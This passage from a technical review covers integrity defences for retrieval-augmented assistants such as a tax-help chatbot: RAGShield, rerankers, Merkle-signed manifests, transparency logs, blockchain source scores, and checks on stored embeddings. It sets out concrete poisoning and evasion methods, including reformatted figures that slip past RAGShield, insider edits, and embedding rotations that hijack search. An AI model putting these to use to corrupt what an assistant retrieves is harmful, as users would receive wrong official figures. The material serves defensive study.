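The main test used 2,742 passages from real IRS documents and 430 attacks built from their content. RAGShield caught all 430, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. Defences based on embeddings missed 82% of attacks on the IRS passages, but the developer had rebuilt those defences from published descriptions, and the originals might do better. In a smaller test with eight questions, a small language model answered none correctly from poisoned passages and seven correctly after RAGShield filtered them. The remaining question was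 about a Medicare premium, and the software failed to match "$185" with "$185.00".

The 1% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The developer tried to evade the software in 139 further cases and succeeded in 43. Every attempt succeeded when the number was spelled out in words, given as a percentage of the previous year's amount, or abbreviated to the form "$15.5K". Both a human reader and the model that writes the answer would interpret all of these correctly.

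A more basic problem is that the register is built from the same documents it protects. It can show that two passages disagree, but not which is right without evidence from outside the collection. If only one page gives a figure and an attacker changes it, there is little to check the new figure against. The developer concedes that the method needs most sources to be honest. Yet in a test with three sources, detection was 83.3% when all were correct and 87.5% when two were poisoned. It fell to 45.8% when all three were poisoned. One explanation is that "detection" here includes noticing a disagreement without resolving it, which would help a human reviewer but not software that must choose a replacement passage.

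The developer's own answer key treats $18,000 as the correct gift-tax exclusion and $19,000 as the attacker's figure, but according to the IRS, $18,000 was the exclusion for 2024 and $19,000 was the exclusion for 2025. The same key uses $15,000 for the standard deduction, the amount first announced for 2025. If each figure doesn't have a year attached, a check that compares sources can flag a legitimate update as an attack.

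The update schedule would have led to a similar mistake. It is set for new IRS figures in October or November, and the IRS (2026) announced the 2027 amounts on 5 November. But the change from $15,000 to $15,750 followed a law signed on 4 July. RAGShield would have sent that change for manual review, and until somebody approved it, the register's majority would have favoured the old figure. Software that relies only on what most pages used to contain has little basis for telling a fraudulent $15,500 from a genuine $15,750.

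Operators can therefore use RAGShield as a consistency check. It can catch an authorised writer who changes one page and forgets to change the others, which a signature check cannot. It is a poor substitute for a hash, because a hash covers the whole text, including words such as "not" and numbers in unusual forms.

### The first version of RAGShield

An earlier version of the work, also from 2026, describes a rather different system and different experiments. The earlier system has five layers, the first of which checks hashes and signatures as documents arrive. The developer tested it on 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. An attack counted as successful if it led to the false answer.

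In these results, signatures stopped only attackers without valid credentials. The signature layer alone cut the success rate of outside attackers from 13% to zero, and that of attackers with forged credentials from 8% to zero. Insiders succeeded 8% of the time with or without the layer, and attackers who had both valid credentials and fake supporting documents succeeded 11% of the time in both cases. The full system, which also looked for contradictions between documents, reduced all of these rates to zero.

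It then failed on a simpler attack, in which an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that differed in a single number, such as 1789 for 1788. Of these attacks, 17.5% succeeded. The contradiction checks examined only new documents, so they skipped the altered copies, which had replaced documents the system already trusted. The embeddings did not reveal the changes either, because the mean similarity between originals and copies was 0.9964.

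The developer proposes recording each document's hash when the system goes live and requiring fresh approval for any change. That would catch the 1789 edit, provided that the insider who makes it cannot also approve it. This is the plain integrity check from the start of this section, with r controlled by someone other than the insider. The later version's 430 out of 430 does not overturn the earlier version's result, because the two versions test different systems on different documents.

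### Rerankers and grading prompts

Many serving systems pass their search results through a reranker before building the prompt. A reranker is a model that analyzes the results more closely and reorders them. The most common type, a cross-encoder, processes the question together with one passage and returns a score. Other rerankers give a language model the whole list to sort. These models judge relevance better than a comparison of embeddings does, but their inputs are still q and d. Without r, even a better reranker cannot show that $15,500 used to be $15,000.

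A large model might remember the right figure from its training and check the truth from memory, but this would fail on a figure newer than the model, such as the 2027 deduction. In Wu and colleagues' test, the rerankers also scored below the language models they came from, although some scored above the retrievers.

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how reranking affects the retrieval of altered passages. They built 100 documents, made a second version of each in which two passages gave a wrong answer, and loaded both versions into one store. For 85% of the 200 questions about those passages, the ordinary search included an altered chunk among the five sent to the model. Using a language model as reranker raised this to 92%, since an altered chunk about the right topic still matches the question well.

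A cross-encoder lowered the figure to 69.5%, but across all 500 questions, the share with the answer-bearing chunk in the top five also fell, from 89% to 76.8%. The cross-encoder was discarding useful chunks generally, including some of the altered ones, so the lower figure is not evidence of protection.

The harm in this experiment was smaller than these rates suggest. Even without a check, at most 3.5% of answers to the affected questions contained the false value. The model more often declined to answer. Zahweh and colleagues note that many of their substituted names were implausible and therefore easy to reject. A deduction of $15,500 is plausible, so a model might not reject it as readily.

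Rerankers also handle old versions poorly, and a signature check doesn't catch these because last year's page still has a valid signature. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, all dated. Of the wrong passages that the rerankers placed above the correct one, 84–98% were out of date, and the rest were current but did not contain the answer. That share may partly reflect how many outdated passages the researchers supplied. On one of the collections in *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026), the original search already favoured the right year and version, and a cross-encoder worsened the results by promoting chunks on the same topic from the wrong years or versions.

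An and colleagues improved a reranker's results on changing facts by up to 27% by rewording its instructions. But a reranker that favors recent documents relies on the dates it is given, and an attacker who can edit the data store can change a date as easily as a figure in the document.

Some systems instead have a language model accept or reject each document. LangChain, a widely used framework for building such systems, publishes an example prompt that instructs the model to accept a document if it contains "keyword(s) or semantic meaning related to the user question". An older LangChain tutorial adds that the test need not be stringent, because its purpose is to filter out erroneous retrievals. The chunk with $15,500 easily passes this test, as it should under those instructions. Operators should not log this step as "document validated", because it checks only relevance.

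A model can check more when its prompt includes a second text for comparison. Zahweh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to compare each new chunk with similar ones already in the store and hold back any that conflicted. A simulated reviewer then settled each conflict correctly. This cut the share of affected questions with an altered chunk in the top five results from 85% to 18%. The comparison missed about a fifth of the conflicting pairs. Typically, these pairs were identical apart from one name or number, and the model's output mentioned the difference but classed it as immaterial.

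## How do hashes, signatures and logs show that data is unchanged?

An integrity check for GOV.UK Chat would need a trusted record that covers about 700,000 chunks, reflects daily edits and can't be changed by anyone who can write to the store. Engineers who distribute software updates have worked on much the same problem, and several of the methods below come from their work.

### From a text to a signed manifest

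If two programs store the same sentence with different line endings, SHA-256 gives unrelated hashes even though the texts look identical on screen. The publisher and the serving system therefore convert every text to an agreed standard form before hashing it, for example with one character encoding and a fixed order for the fields of a record. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a design for systems that connect language models to outside tools, uses this step to reduce false alarms. Standardising a text doesn't stop attackers, and if it discards too much, they can change the text's meaning without changing its hash. For example, the toy hash from earlier uses only digits, so changing "single" to "married" would leave it at 366.

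The publisher then hashes each chunk together with its context, such as the page address, heading, version and date. If the hash covered only the sentence containing $16,600, an attacker could move that sentence under the 2026 heading and the check would still pass. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a scheme for speech recordings, includes the recording's identifier and the chunk's position in every hash. The fields also need clear boundaries. Without them, version 1 of chunk 21 and version 12 of chunk 1 would both become "121".

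A store attacker could still rewrite a chunk and its hash together. If the publisher lists all the hashes in a manifest and signs it, the attacker can't alter or add a chunk without causing a mismatch. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) recommends that the manifest also record the embedding model, how the text was split and indexed, and where the documents came from. An authorised writer can still alter or add chunks and sign the result.

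When the serving system reads a chunk, it checks the manifest's signature, hashes the chunk in standard form and looks for that hash in the list. The chunk could still change between this check and its use. *Caleta* (2026), a design for running language models on local machines, compares a model file's size and SHA-256 hash with a manifest, but somebody could still replace the file before the software loads it. A serving system has the same problem if it verifies a chunk in the store and then fetches it again for the prompt. It can avoid this by reading the chunk once and using the copy it hashed.

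These checks take little time. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis stored 950 passages and their index on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Verifying the signature and hashes took about 4.4 milliseconds, while computing the embeddings took 28.8 minutes. But their manifest covered whole files, so a single altered passage made the device reject the entire collection. An operator who wants to withhold only the altered passage and keep serving the rest needs a hash for each passage.

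### Merkle trees

A list of 32-byte hashes for 1,048,576 chunks takes about 34 megabytes, which is a lot to send to somebody who wants to check one passage. With a Merkle tree, that check needs much less data. Software hashes every chunk, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The publisher signs only the root.

We can show the computation with the toy hash and four chunks. The first three hold the standard deduction for a single taxpayer in 2027, 2026 and 2025, and the fourth holds the deduction for a married couple in 2025. To hash a pair, we write each of the two hashes as three digits and run all six digits through the toy function, starting from 1 instead of 0.

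```
                082
             /       \
          127         613
         /   \       /   \
       366   546   604   598
        |     |     |     |
     16600 16100 15750 31500
```

With the toy private key, the publisher's signature on the root, 082, is 622, since 622 cubed leaves a remainder of 82 when divided by 1003. To prove that the 2027 chunk belongs to the signed set, the store sends the chunk with two hashes, 546 and 613, and their positions. The checker hashes 16600 to get 366, combines that with 546 to get 127, and combines 127 with 613 to get 082, the signed root. If an attacker changes the figure to 18600, the same steps give 128, 095 and 123, and the check fails because 123 doesn't match the root.

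Doubling the number of chunks adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for 1,048,576 (2^20) chunks therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The different starting value for pairs prevents a forgery. Without it, an attacker could present "366546" as a chunk. Its hash would be 127, so the attacker would need only 613 to reach the signed root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, also distinguishes chunks from pairs, by putting a different byte in front of each before hashing.

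Shukla and Joshi's Proof-Carrying Answers protocol applies Merkle proofs to RAG. According to *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026), every retrieved chunk comes with a signature and a Merkle proof, and the system releases a claim only if all the chunks that support it pass verification. The protocol relies on a single signer, so it gives no protection if that signer is dishonest.

A wrong root shows that something changed but not what. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) builds trees over the rows and columns of a table and finds the altered entry by comparing its hashes with those of an authentic copy. The prototype has to download that whole copy, although the owner could publish the hashes instead. If the water company kept those hashes, it would not have to stop using every pump's features because of one bad service record.

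### Deletion, rollback and freezing

If an attacker deletes the 2027 chunk, every remaining chunk still has a valid proof, and the search may return the 2026 chunk and its $16,100 figure. A proof covers only the chunks the search returns, so the serving system can detect a deletion only by comparing the full store with the full manifest.

Even that comparison fails if the attacker restores last year's store together with last year's manifest, which still has a valid signature. The usual defence against this rollback is a version counter. Each new manifest has a higher number than the last, and the serving system rejects any manifest whose number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted.

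Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested nine attacks on updates to their collection. A basic check of the signature and hashes stopped three. A fuller check that also covered the version, expiry date, embedding model and signing key stopped all nine.

| Update offered to the device | Basic check | What the fuller check found |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Key not on the trusted list |
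| Altered passage | Rejected | Hash mismatch |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Hash mismatch |
| Older version | Accepted | Version number too low |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Version number not higher |
| Expired version | Accepted | Expiry date passed |
| Built for another embedding model | Accepted | Incompatible model |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Key revoked |
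| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Signature does not fit the named key |

The extra checks added about 0.02 milliseconds. The last row comes from a mistake in the researchers' own code. Their first version accepted a signature from any trusted key, including the revoked one, but checked only whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. A thief with a revoked key could therefore sign with it, name the current key and pass. The researchers found the mistake in review, corrected it and repeated the tests, so the nine-out-of-nine result is for the corrected code. The tests also assumed that an attacker cannot reset the version number stored on the device. To prevent a similar loss in an open-source project's update software, Morphir's *Tool release metadata* requires that clearing the cache never remove the current list of trusted keys.

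Version counters do not help if the attacker blocks every new version. This is an "indefinite freeze attack" in the terminology of The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates. An attacker who had blocked updates to a tax assistant after the law of July 2025 could have kept it answering $15,000 instead of $15,750 without altering any data. Expiry dates limit the damage. If every manifest expires after a day, the serving system will detect within a day that no new one has arrived, provided the attacker cannot change its clock.

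The publisher then has to sign a fresh manifest every day, even when nothing has changed, and a missed signature can take the assistant out of service. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from a software-signing project, describes these "heartbeats" as the framework's most controversial part because they address a narrow threat. The threat is broader for an assistant that answers questions about current rules, because an outdated figure makes its answer wrong.

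### Dividing the signing work

A key that signs every day usually has to sit on a server connected to a network, where an intruder may steal it. The Update Framework therefore gives different tasks to different keys. Uptane, a related standard for software in vehicles, defines the main roles, and they carry over to a tax assistant fairly directly:

- The **targets** key signs the hashes of the chunks themselves.
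- The **snapshot** key signs a statement of which lists belong together, so an attacker cannot combine this year's tax pages with last year's benefit pages.
- The **timestamp** key signs the short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.
- The **root** key signs the list of valid keys for all the roles and can revoke them. It can stay offline in a safe.

Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new versions but cannot sign a false figure of $18,600. The operator can then use the root key to replace the stolen key.

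Several people can also share one role. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis let a single key add new chunks but require signatures from several editors to change or delete an existing one. Their device combined this rule with version checks and a public log, and it rejected all 12 attacks they tried on the structure of updates. Under this scheme, one compromised account could not overwrite the chunk that gives $16,600, but it could still add a second chunk that gives $18,600. The assistant could then answer from either signed chunk.

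### Append-only logs

Someone with all the necessary keys can sign two manifests with the same version number, then send one with $16,600 to auditors and one with $18,600 to the public assistant. Both manifests have a valid signature and the correct version number, so only comparing them would reveal the fraud.

A transparency log, which is a public append-only list, makes that comparison routine. Laurie and colleagues designed theirs for the certificates that identify websites, but note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The serving system would accept a manifest only with proof that it appears in the log. The publisher would watch the log for manifests it did not issue, and a second manifest with the same number would be visible there.

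The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that adding new entries did not change the old ones. Suppose the four figures in the diagram are the log's first four entries, and a reader has kept the root, 082. Somebody then adds 15000, whose hash is 701. Combining 082 with 701 gives a new root of 112. The operator announces 112 and supplies 701, so the reader can repeat the calculation and confirm that the log still contains the first four entries unchanged. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

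A log detects misuse but does not prevent it. If an insider signs the $18,600 figure and nobody is watching the log, the entry will be recorded but the assistant will still repeat the figure. A dishonest log operator can also show different lists to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues treat the log as a trusted third party. Readers can rely less on the operator if they exchange the roots they have seen, because two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. A log adds little protection if it runs on the same server as the store, under the same administrator.

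### Stolen keys and weakened algorithms

An attacker who can write to the data store and has stolen the signing key can sign altered data so that it passes verification. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the private key off the machines that serve users, which need only the public key. After a theft, they have to revoke the key and decide what to do about everything it signed. The date inside a manifest is little help because the thief can write any date. A transparency log helps more because it shows which manifests were logged before the theft.

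Signature algorithms can also fail. A large quantum computer could work out private keys for RSA and for Ed25519, the scheme that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

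Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to move faster and to build systems whose algorithms can be replaced (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A Merkle tree makes replacement fairly easy for stored documents, because one signature on the root covers a million chunks and the publisher can sign the same root again with a new algorithm. Replacement is harder for sensors, because a device may have its signing method built in. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

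### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed metadata that tie a media file, such as a photograph or recording, to statements about its origin and edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking where media and other data came from.

Suppose the water company's model also uses photographs of pressure gauges. A valid credential would show that a photograph has not changed since a particular camera or program signed it, but not that the technician photographed the right pump. The agencies' sheet also warns that metadata alone cannot establish whether content is "true". A missing credential proves little, because many cameras do not produce credentials and many websites strip metadata from uploaded files.

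Ordinary processing can also break the link between a credential and its file. For example, recompressing a photograph changes its bytes and therefore its hash. *MerkleSpeech* avoids this problem for speech by hashing a fingerprint of how each stretch of audio sounds. But a fingerprint that survives compression has to tolerate small changes, so this method is unsuitable for detecting a changed digit in a tax table. A credential for a whole document also stops matching once ingestion software splits the document into chunks, so a RAG operator still needs a separate manifest.

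### Source scores on a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many independent computers copy and extend under shared rules. As long as most of them follow those rules, no single operator can rewrite the log or show different histories to different readers. Some recent proposals use a blockchain to store trust scores for each source or document in a RAG system.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a reliability score for each source on Ethereum, a public blockchain. A source's score rises when its documents contribute to a correct answer and falls when they contribute to a wrong one. A reranker combines this score with each document's relevance. If the two are weighted equally, a document with a relevance of 0.9 from a source rated 0.2 gets 0.55, so it ranks below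 a document with a relevance of 0.7 from a source rated 1, which gets 0.85.

One test of reliability scores used six simulated sources, with anywhere from none to all of the correct answer words replaced by random ones. A small language model answered 31% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 43% or 50% with reliability scores, depending on how the system calculated them. When each source held only part of the documents, the scores raised accuracy only from 29% to about 30%, because the most reliable source often lacked the relevant document. The 50% is higher than the 44% that ordinary retrieval reached with entirely clean documents, which suggests that the set-ups differed in more than data quality.

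This gain does not depend on the blockchain. The experiment compared retrieval with and without scores, and the same scores in an ordinary database should improve the answers equally. The blockchain protects the history of the scores, but only partly. In the published pseudocode, the contract (the program on the blockchain that manages the scores) checks that each source signed a digest of the query and the current scores. It then records whatever new scores the chatbot's operator submits, and does not recalculate them. An operator could also reuse old signatures to make further changes, and Lu and colleagues describe a defence against this only as an optional addition.

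Each score update in the test cost 2.6 cents on its own, or 1.1 cents in a batch of 20, at October 2025 prices. Updating five sources after each of GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions would have cost about $1,150. These costs rise and fall in proportion to network fees, which vary with demand.

In *TrustRAG*, by Liu and colleagues, experts score each document before the system uses it. A blockchain stores hashes of the document's text and embedding, and cryptographic proofs show that every vote came from a registered expert without revealing the expert's identity or score. This secrecy, which an ordinary signed log does not provide, could protect experts from bribes or retaliation. Creating the proof for one vote took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and combining the votes on a document took about 1.1 seconds. Both steps happen before any user asks a question.

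The experts' time would cost far more than the computing. If 20 experts, the smallest group in the speed tests, each spent one minute on every one of GOV.UK Chat's roughly 100,000 pages, they would need about 33,000 hours in total. Editing a page changes its hash, so the page would need new votes to get a score. Liu and colleagues state that a high score means endorsement, not truth, and that their system makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it. They measured speed and the detection of tampered votes, but not whether the scores improve answers.

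A blockchain's main advantage over a signed log is that readers don't have to trust a single log operator. That could matter to a group of hospitals and regulators with no curator they all accept, the kind of setting Liu and colleagues have in mind. GOV.UK Chat, however, answers from the government's own pages, so its users already have to trust the government for the figures. If a few outside organisations also kept a signed log's roots, the log would expose most of the same tampering without network fees or a vote on every edit.

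## How can stored vectors and search results be checked against the text?

A vector search uses only the embeddings, and a signature does not show that they match the texts. A publisher can therefore steer the search by pairing texts that pass any review with embeddings that do not match them.

Suppose the tax-help assistant's store holds two official chunks, one giving $16,600 for 2027 and the other $16,100 for 2026. A dishonest publisher leaves both texts unchanged but supplies the 2026 chunk with an embedding that is closer to questions about 2027 than the 2027 chunk's embedding is. When a user asks about 2027, the search ranks the 2026 chunk first, and the assistant may answer $16,100.

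Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the text-vector integrity gap. Their paper *Signed but Steerable* measures what an attacker can do with it and tests ways to close it. They focus mainly on offline devices that receive signed packages of text with precomputed embeddings, because a small device takes a long time to compute its own. But the gap exists in any vector database that accepts embeddings from its writers.

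### Why honest embeddings do not match exactly

The obvious way to check a stored embedding is to run the text through the same embedding model again and compare the results. But the two embeddings will rarely match to the last digit, even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An embedding model performs a huge number of additions, and their order depends on the processor, the software and the number of texts in each batch.

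None of the set-ups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested gave identical results under all conditions. With 32-bit numbers the differences were tiny, at most 0.04° between embeddings from a desktop processor and a Raspberry Pi. With 8-bit arithmetic, which saves time on small devices, the differences were far larger, and a text's embedding could depend on which other texts were in its batch. The median cosine similarity between 8-bit and 32-bit embeddings of the same passage was 0.956. To accept all but 0.1% of honestly computed embeddings, a check had to allow similarities as low as 0.904, or an angle of 25.3°.

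A verifier (the device or auditor doing the check) therefore has to accept any embedding within some angle of its own result, so an attacker can alter an embedding by up to that angle and still pass.

### The margin law

How much the attacker gains depends on how narrowly the right chunk wins the search. Let θ_g be the angle between the question's embedding and the right chunk's, and θ_c the angle between the question's and the closest wrong chunk's. The right chunk's angular margin is the difference:

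m = θ_c − θ_g

Suppose the verifier accepts an embedding if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least τ. The permitted angle is then α = arccos τ. The attacker's best move is to turn the closest wrong chunk's embedding straight towards the question by the full α, which reduces its angle from θ_c to θ_c − α. No permitted change brings it closer. The wrong chunk takes first place, and so hijacks the question, if θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as

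m < α

A tolerance of 0.999 still permits an angle α of 2.56°. Suppose the right chunk lies 30° from the question and the closest wrong chunk lies at 32°, a margin of 2°. The attacker can move the wrong chunk to 29.44°, so it ranks above the right one. If the wrong chunk lies at 35.2°, the margin is 5.2°, and the attacker can bring it only to 32.64°. An attacker who can also tamper with the right chunk's embedding could push that chunk out to 32.56°, but it would still be closer to the question by 0.08°. In general, an attacker who can move both chunks succeeds if the margin is below 2α, but the paper's figures assume that the attacker moves only the wrong chunk.

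For a set of questions, the share that an attacker can hijack is the share of margins below the permitted angle:

HR(τ) = (number of questions with m < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. An operator can calculate it from honest embeddings and a log of past questions, without running an attack. It matched a simulated attack exactly at every tolerance, as expected, because the simulated attacker made the same rotation as in the derivation. The small size of the margins is a more informative result.

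### How many questions an attacker can hijack

The main test used SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. The median margin was 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for MiniLM. The table gives the share of questions an attacker could hijack. "Wording known" means the attacker has the user's exact question. "Wording unknown" means the attacker has only other questions about the same passage and aims at their average.

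| Tolerance | Angle | Wording known, BGE-M3 | Wording known, MiniLM | Wording unknown, BGE-M3 | Wording unknown, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 (32-bit noise) | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 (8-bit threshold) | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

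At the 8-bit threshold, the check offers almost no protection against someone who knows the question. A stricter threshold would not help, because 0.956 would reject half of the honest 8-bit embeddings, and even 0.95 would let an attacker hijack 91.9% of the MiniLM questions. The threshold comes from measurements of MiniLM, so the last row for BGE-M3 assumes that model needs the same tolerance.

These percentages cover only questions for which the right passage ranked first before any tampering, which were 78% of the answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. As a share of all answerable questions, the exposure at 0.999 is therefore about 19% with BGE-M3 and 12% with MiniLM. The law also treats each question separately. An attacker could hijack any one exposed question by changing one embedding, but could not necessarily hijack them all in the same store.

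Some hijacks would do no harm because the wrong document contains the same information as the right one. On four other public collections, 32-bit noise alone exposed up to 5.5% of questions, but most of those cases involved exact duplicates of the right document. Without the duplicates, at most 1.2% were exposed. Swapping the two tax chunks is worse because it gives the taxpayer the wrong amount. The margin between them is also likely to be small, since chunks that differ only in the year and the amount probably have very similar embeddings.

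### From a hijacked search to a wrong answer

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested such an attack on a complete system, with a three-billion-parameter language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5. They asked the model 100 answerable questions and added one chunk to the store, an editorial note stating that the requested information was not in the collection. The note's embedding was as close to each question as the check allowed, and the model received the top three chunks.

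| Check on embeddings | Note among the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| 8-bit threshold | 94% | 39% | 50% |

The 0.999 check did well here, although it leaves a quarter of the BGE-M3 questions open to hijacking. The note was off-topic, so its embedding had to be moved much further than a close competitor's would. The 2026 tax chunk, for example, starts near the question and would need a smaller change.

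This particular note turned correct answers into refusals. Wrong answers stayed about level, at 12% before the attack and 11% after it. The result also assumes that a reviewer had approved the note. A reviewer might well question a note that says information in the same collection does not exist, but would have less reason to question last year's official tax page.

### Compressed stores

Large vector stores often compress their embeddings to save memory, which adds errors. Scalar quantisation rounds each number in the embedding to one of a fixed set of levels, such as 256 for an 8-bit code. Product quantisation cuts the embedding into short pieces and replaces each with the index of the most similar entry in a codebook, a list of typical pieces. Binary codes keep only the sign of each number. For example, the deduction chunk's (4, 3) becomes (+, +), which points along (1, 1), about 8° from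 the original. The error is larger in real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers.

An auditor who compares a recomputed embedding with a compressed one has to tolerate this error, or honest chunks will fail. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance at the largest error they found in honest data and applied the margin law to five collections and both models:

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions open to hijacking |
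|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar codes | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar codes | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary codes | 41–47° | 100% |

They also attacked a product-quantised index in FAISS, the search library, containing 57,638 documents from a set of financial questions and answers. For each of 60 randomly chosen target questions, the attacker took a wrong document that ranked between 11th and 60th before the attack. The attack program swapped in the codebook entries that raised the document's score most, then undid the least useful swaps until the result fell within the audit's tolerance of about 38°. All 60 altered documents passed the audit, and 15 ranked first (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 37%).

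That is far below the 100% that the margin law gives for the same index, but this attacker had a harder task. The law assumes that the attacker starts with the closest wrong document and can turn the embedding in any direction. This attacker started with a more distant document and could use only codebook entries. The program also chose the swap that looked best at each step without searching all combinations, so a better program might succeed more often.

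### Comparing codes instead of angles

Compression also makes a much stricter check possible. Suppose a store keeps each number to one decimal place. The publisher's computer calculates 0.8312348 and the verifier's calculates 0.8312346, but both round to 0.8. If the verifier compresses its own result in the same way, it can require the two codes to match exactly, with no allowance for compression error.

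The exception is a number close to a rounding boundary. The publisher might calculate it as 0.8500001, which rounds to 0.9, while the verifier gets 0.8499999, which rounds to 0.8. The verifier therefore treats a number as ambiguous if its own value lies within a very narrow band around a boundary. It accepts either of the two neighbouring codes for an ambiguous number and requires an exact match for all others. A dishonest publisher can't extend this tolerance to more numbers, because the verifier uses only its own calculation to decide which are ambiguous.

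After accepting a chunk, the verifier overwrites the stored codes with its own. This removes the publisher's only remaining influence, the choice between neighbouring codes. Even without this step, a publisher who always picked the more useful code could hijack no questions with MiniLM and at most 0.16% with BGE-M3 at the calibrated band widths.

The verifier could repair a tampered store by overwriting the codes without comparing them first, but nobody would find out about the tampering. The comparison lets the operator reject the package, log the mismatch and investigate the account that wrote it.

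Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested the method across graphics chips and ordinary processors on a desktop and an Apple laptop, and between the desktop and the Raspberry Pi. Without a band, about 99% or more of honest MiniLM embeddings matched in every format, but only about 91% of honest BGE-M3 embeddings matched with 8-bit codes. A band of three millionths was enough to accept every honest embedding in all the tests. The coarser codes needed the narrowest bands or none, so they are the easiest to check exactly, even though they are the worst for a tolerance check. The method also caught all 60 altered documents from the FAISS attack.

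The check depends on the publisher and verifier using the same embedding model with the same settings. The codebook must also come from a trusted source, because anyone who can change it can change what every code means. The paper recommends listing hashes of the codebook and model settings in the signed manifest, and never accepting a codebook from the party whose codes are being checked. The band widths are measurements from a few machines, not guarantees, so an operator should measure them again after changing hardware or software.

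A simpler option for uncompressed embeddings is for the operator to compute them from the text and ignore the publisher's. Any changes the publisher makes to its embeddings then have no effect on the search.

### What recomputation costs

Either method requires embedding every chunk again. On the Raspberry Pi, MiniLM took 73 seconds to embed 1,745 short passages with 32-bit numbers and 42 seconds with 8-bit numbers. Embedding also competes with the language model for the processor. Checking eight passages a second slowed the model's output by 23–31%, and embedding at full speed slowed it by 64–74%. Such a device should therefore run these checks when nobody is asking questions.

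On larger machines, embedding time depends mostly on the model. The laptop's graphics chip embedded 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with the small model MiniLM, but took 462 seconds to embed 5,000 with the larger BGE-M3. At those speeds, embedding GOV.UK Chat's 700,000 chunks would take about 21 minutes with MiniLM and 18 hours with BGE-M3, if the chunks were about as long as the test documents. After that, only new and edited chunks would need embedding, and none of this work would delay an answer.

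The tests used flat indexes, in which a search compares the question with every stored embedding. Many production databases instead link each embedding to its neighbours and search by following the links. An attacker who cut the links to the 2027 chunk could hide it even if its text and codes were correct. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis leave such indexes to future work.

### Signing each embedding with VectorPin

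Recomputing an embedding shows whether it matches its text at that moment. An operator can sign a matching pair to detect later changes without embedding everything again. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, a format for these signatures.

Each embedding gets a small record, called a pin, that contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the embedding, the name of the embedding model, the time and a signature over all of these. A verifier with the public key reports a source mismatch if an attacker changes $16,600 to $18,600 in the text, and a tampered vector if the attacker changes the embedding. A pin signed with an unknown key also fails verification. Wanger suggests that operators quarantine a changed embedding but handle a source mismatch differently, since it may come from an ordinary update that nobody re-signed.

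The work started from a different threat, that an engineer who can write embeddings and read backups might hide confidential data in the embeddings' digits to smuggle it out. Wanger first tried to catch this with two standard anomaly detectors, which learn what normal embeddings look like. Their scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. On embeddings from one OpenAI model, at least one detector scored 0.85 or more against every change that clearly moved an embedding's direction. But against small rotations, which keep the angles between embeddings the same, both detectors scored about 0.5 with every model and collection tested. An attacker with access to the detectors could also evade them by other means. All of these changes alter the embedding's hash, so a pin detects them.

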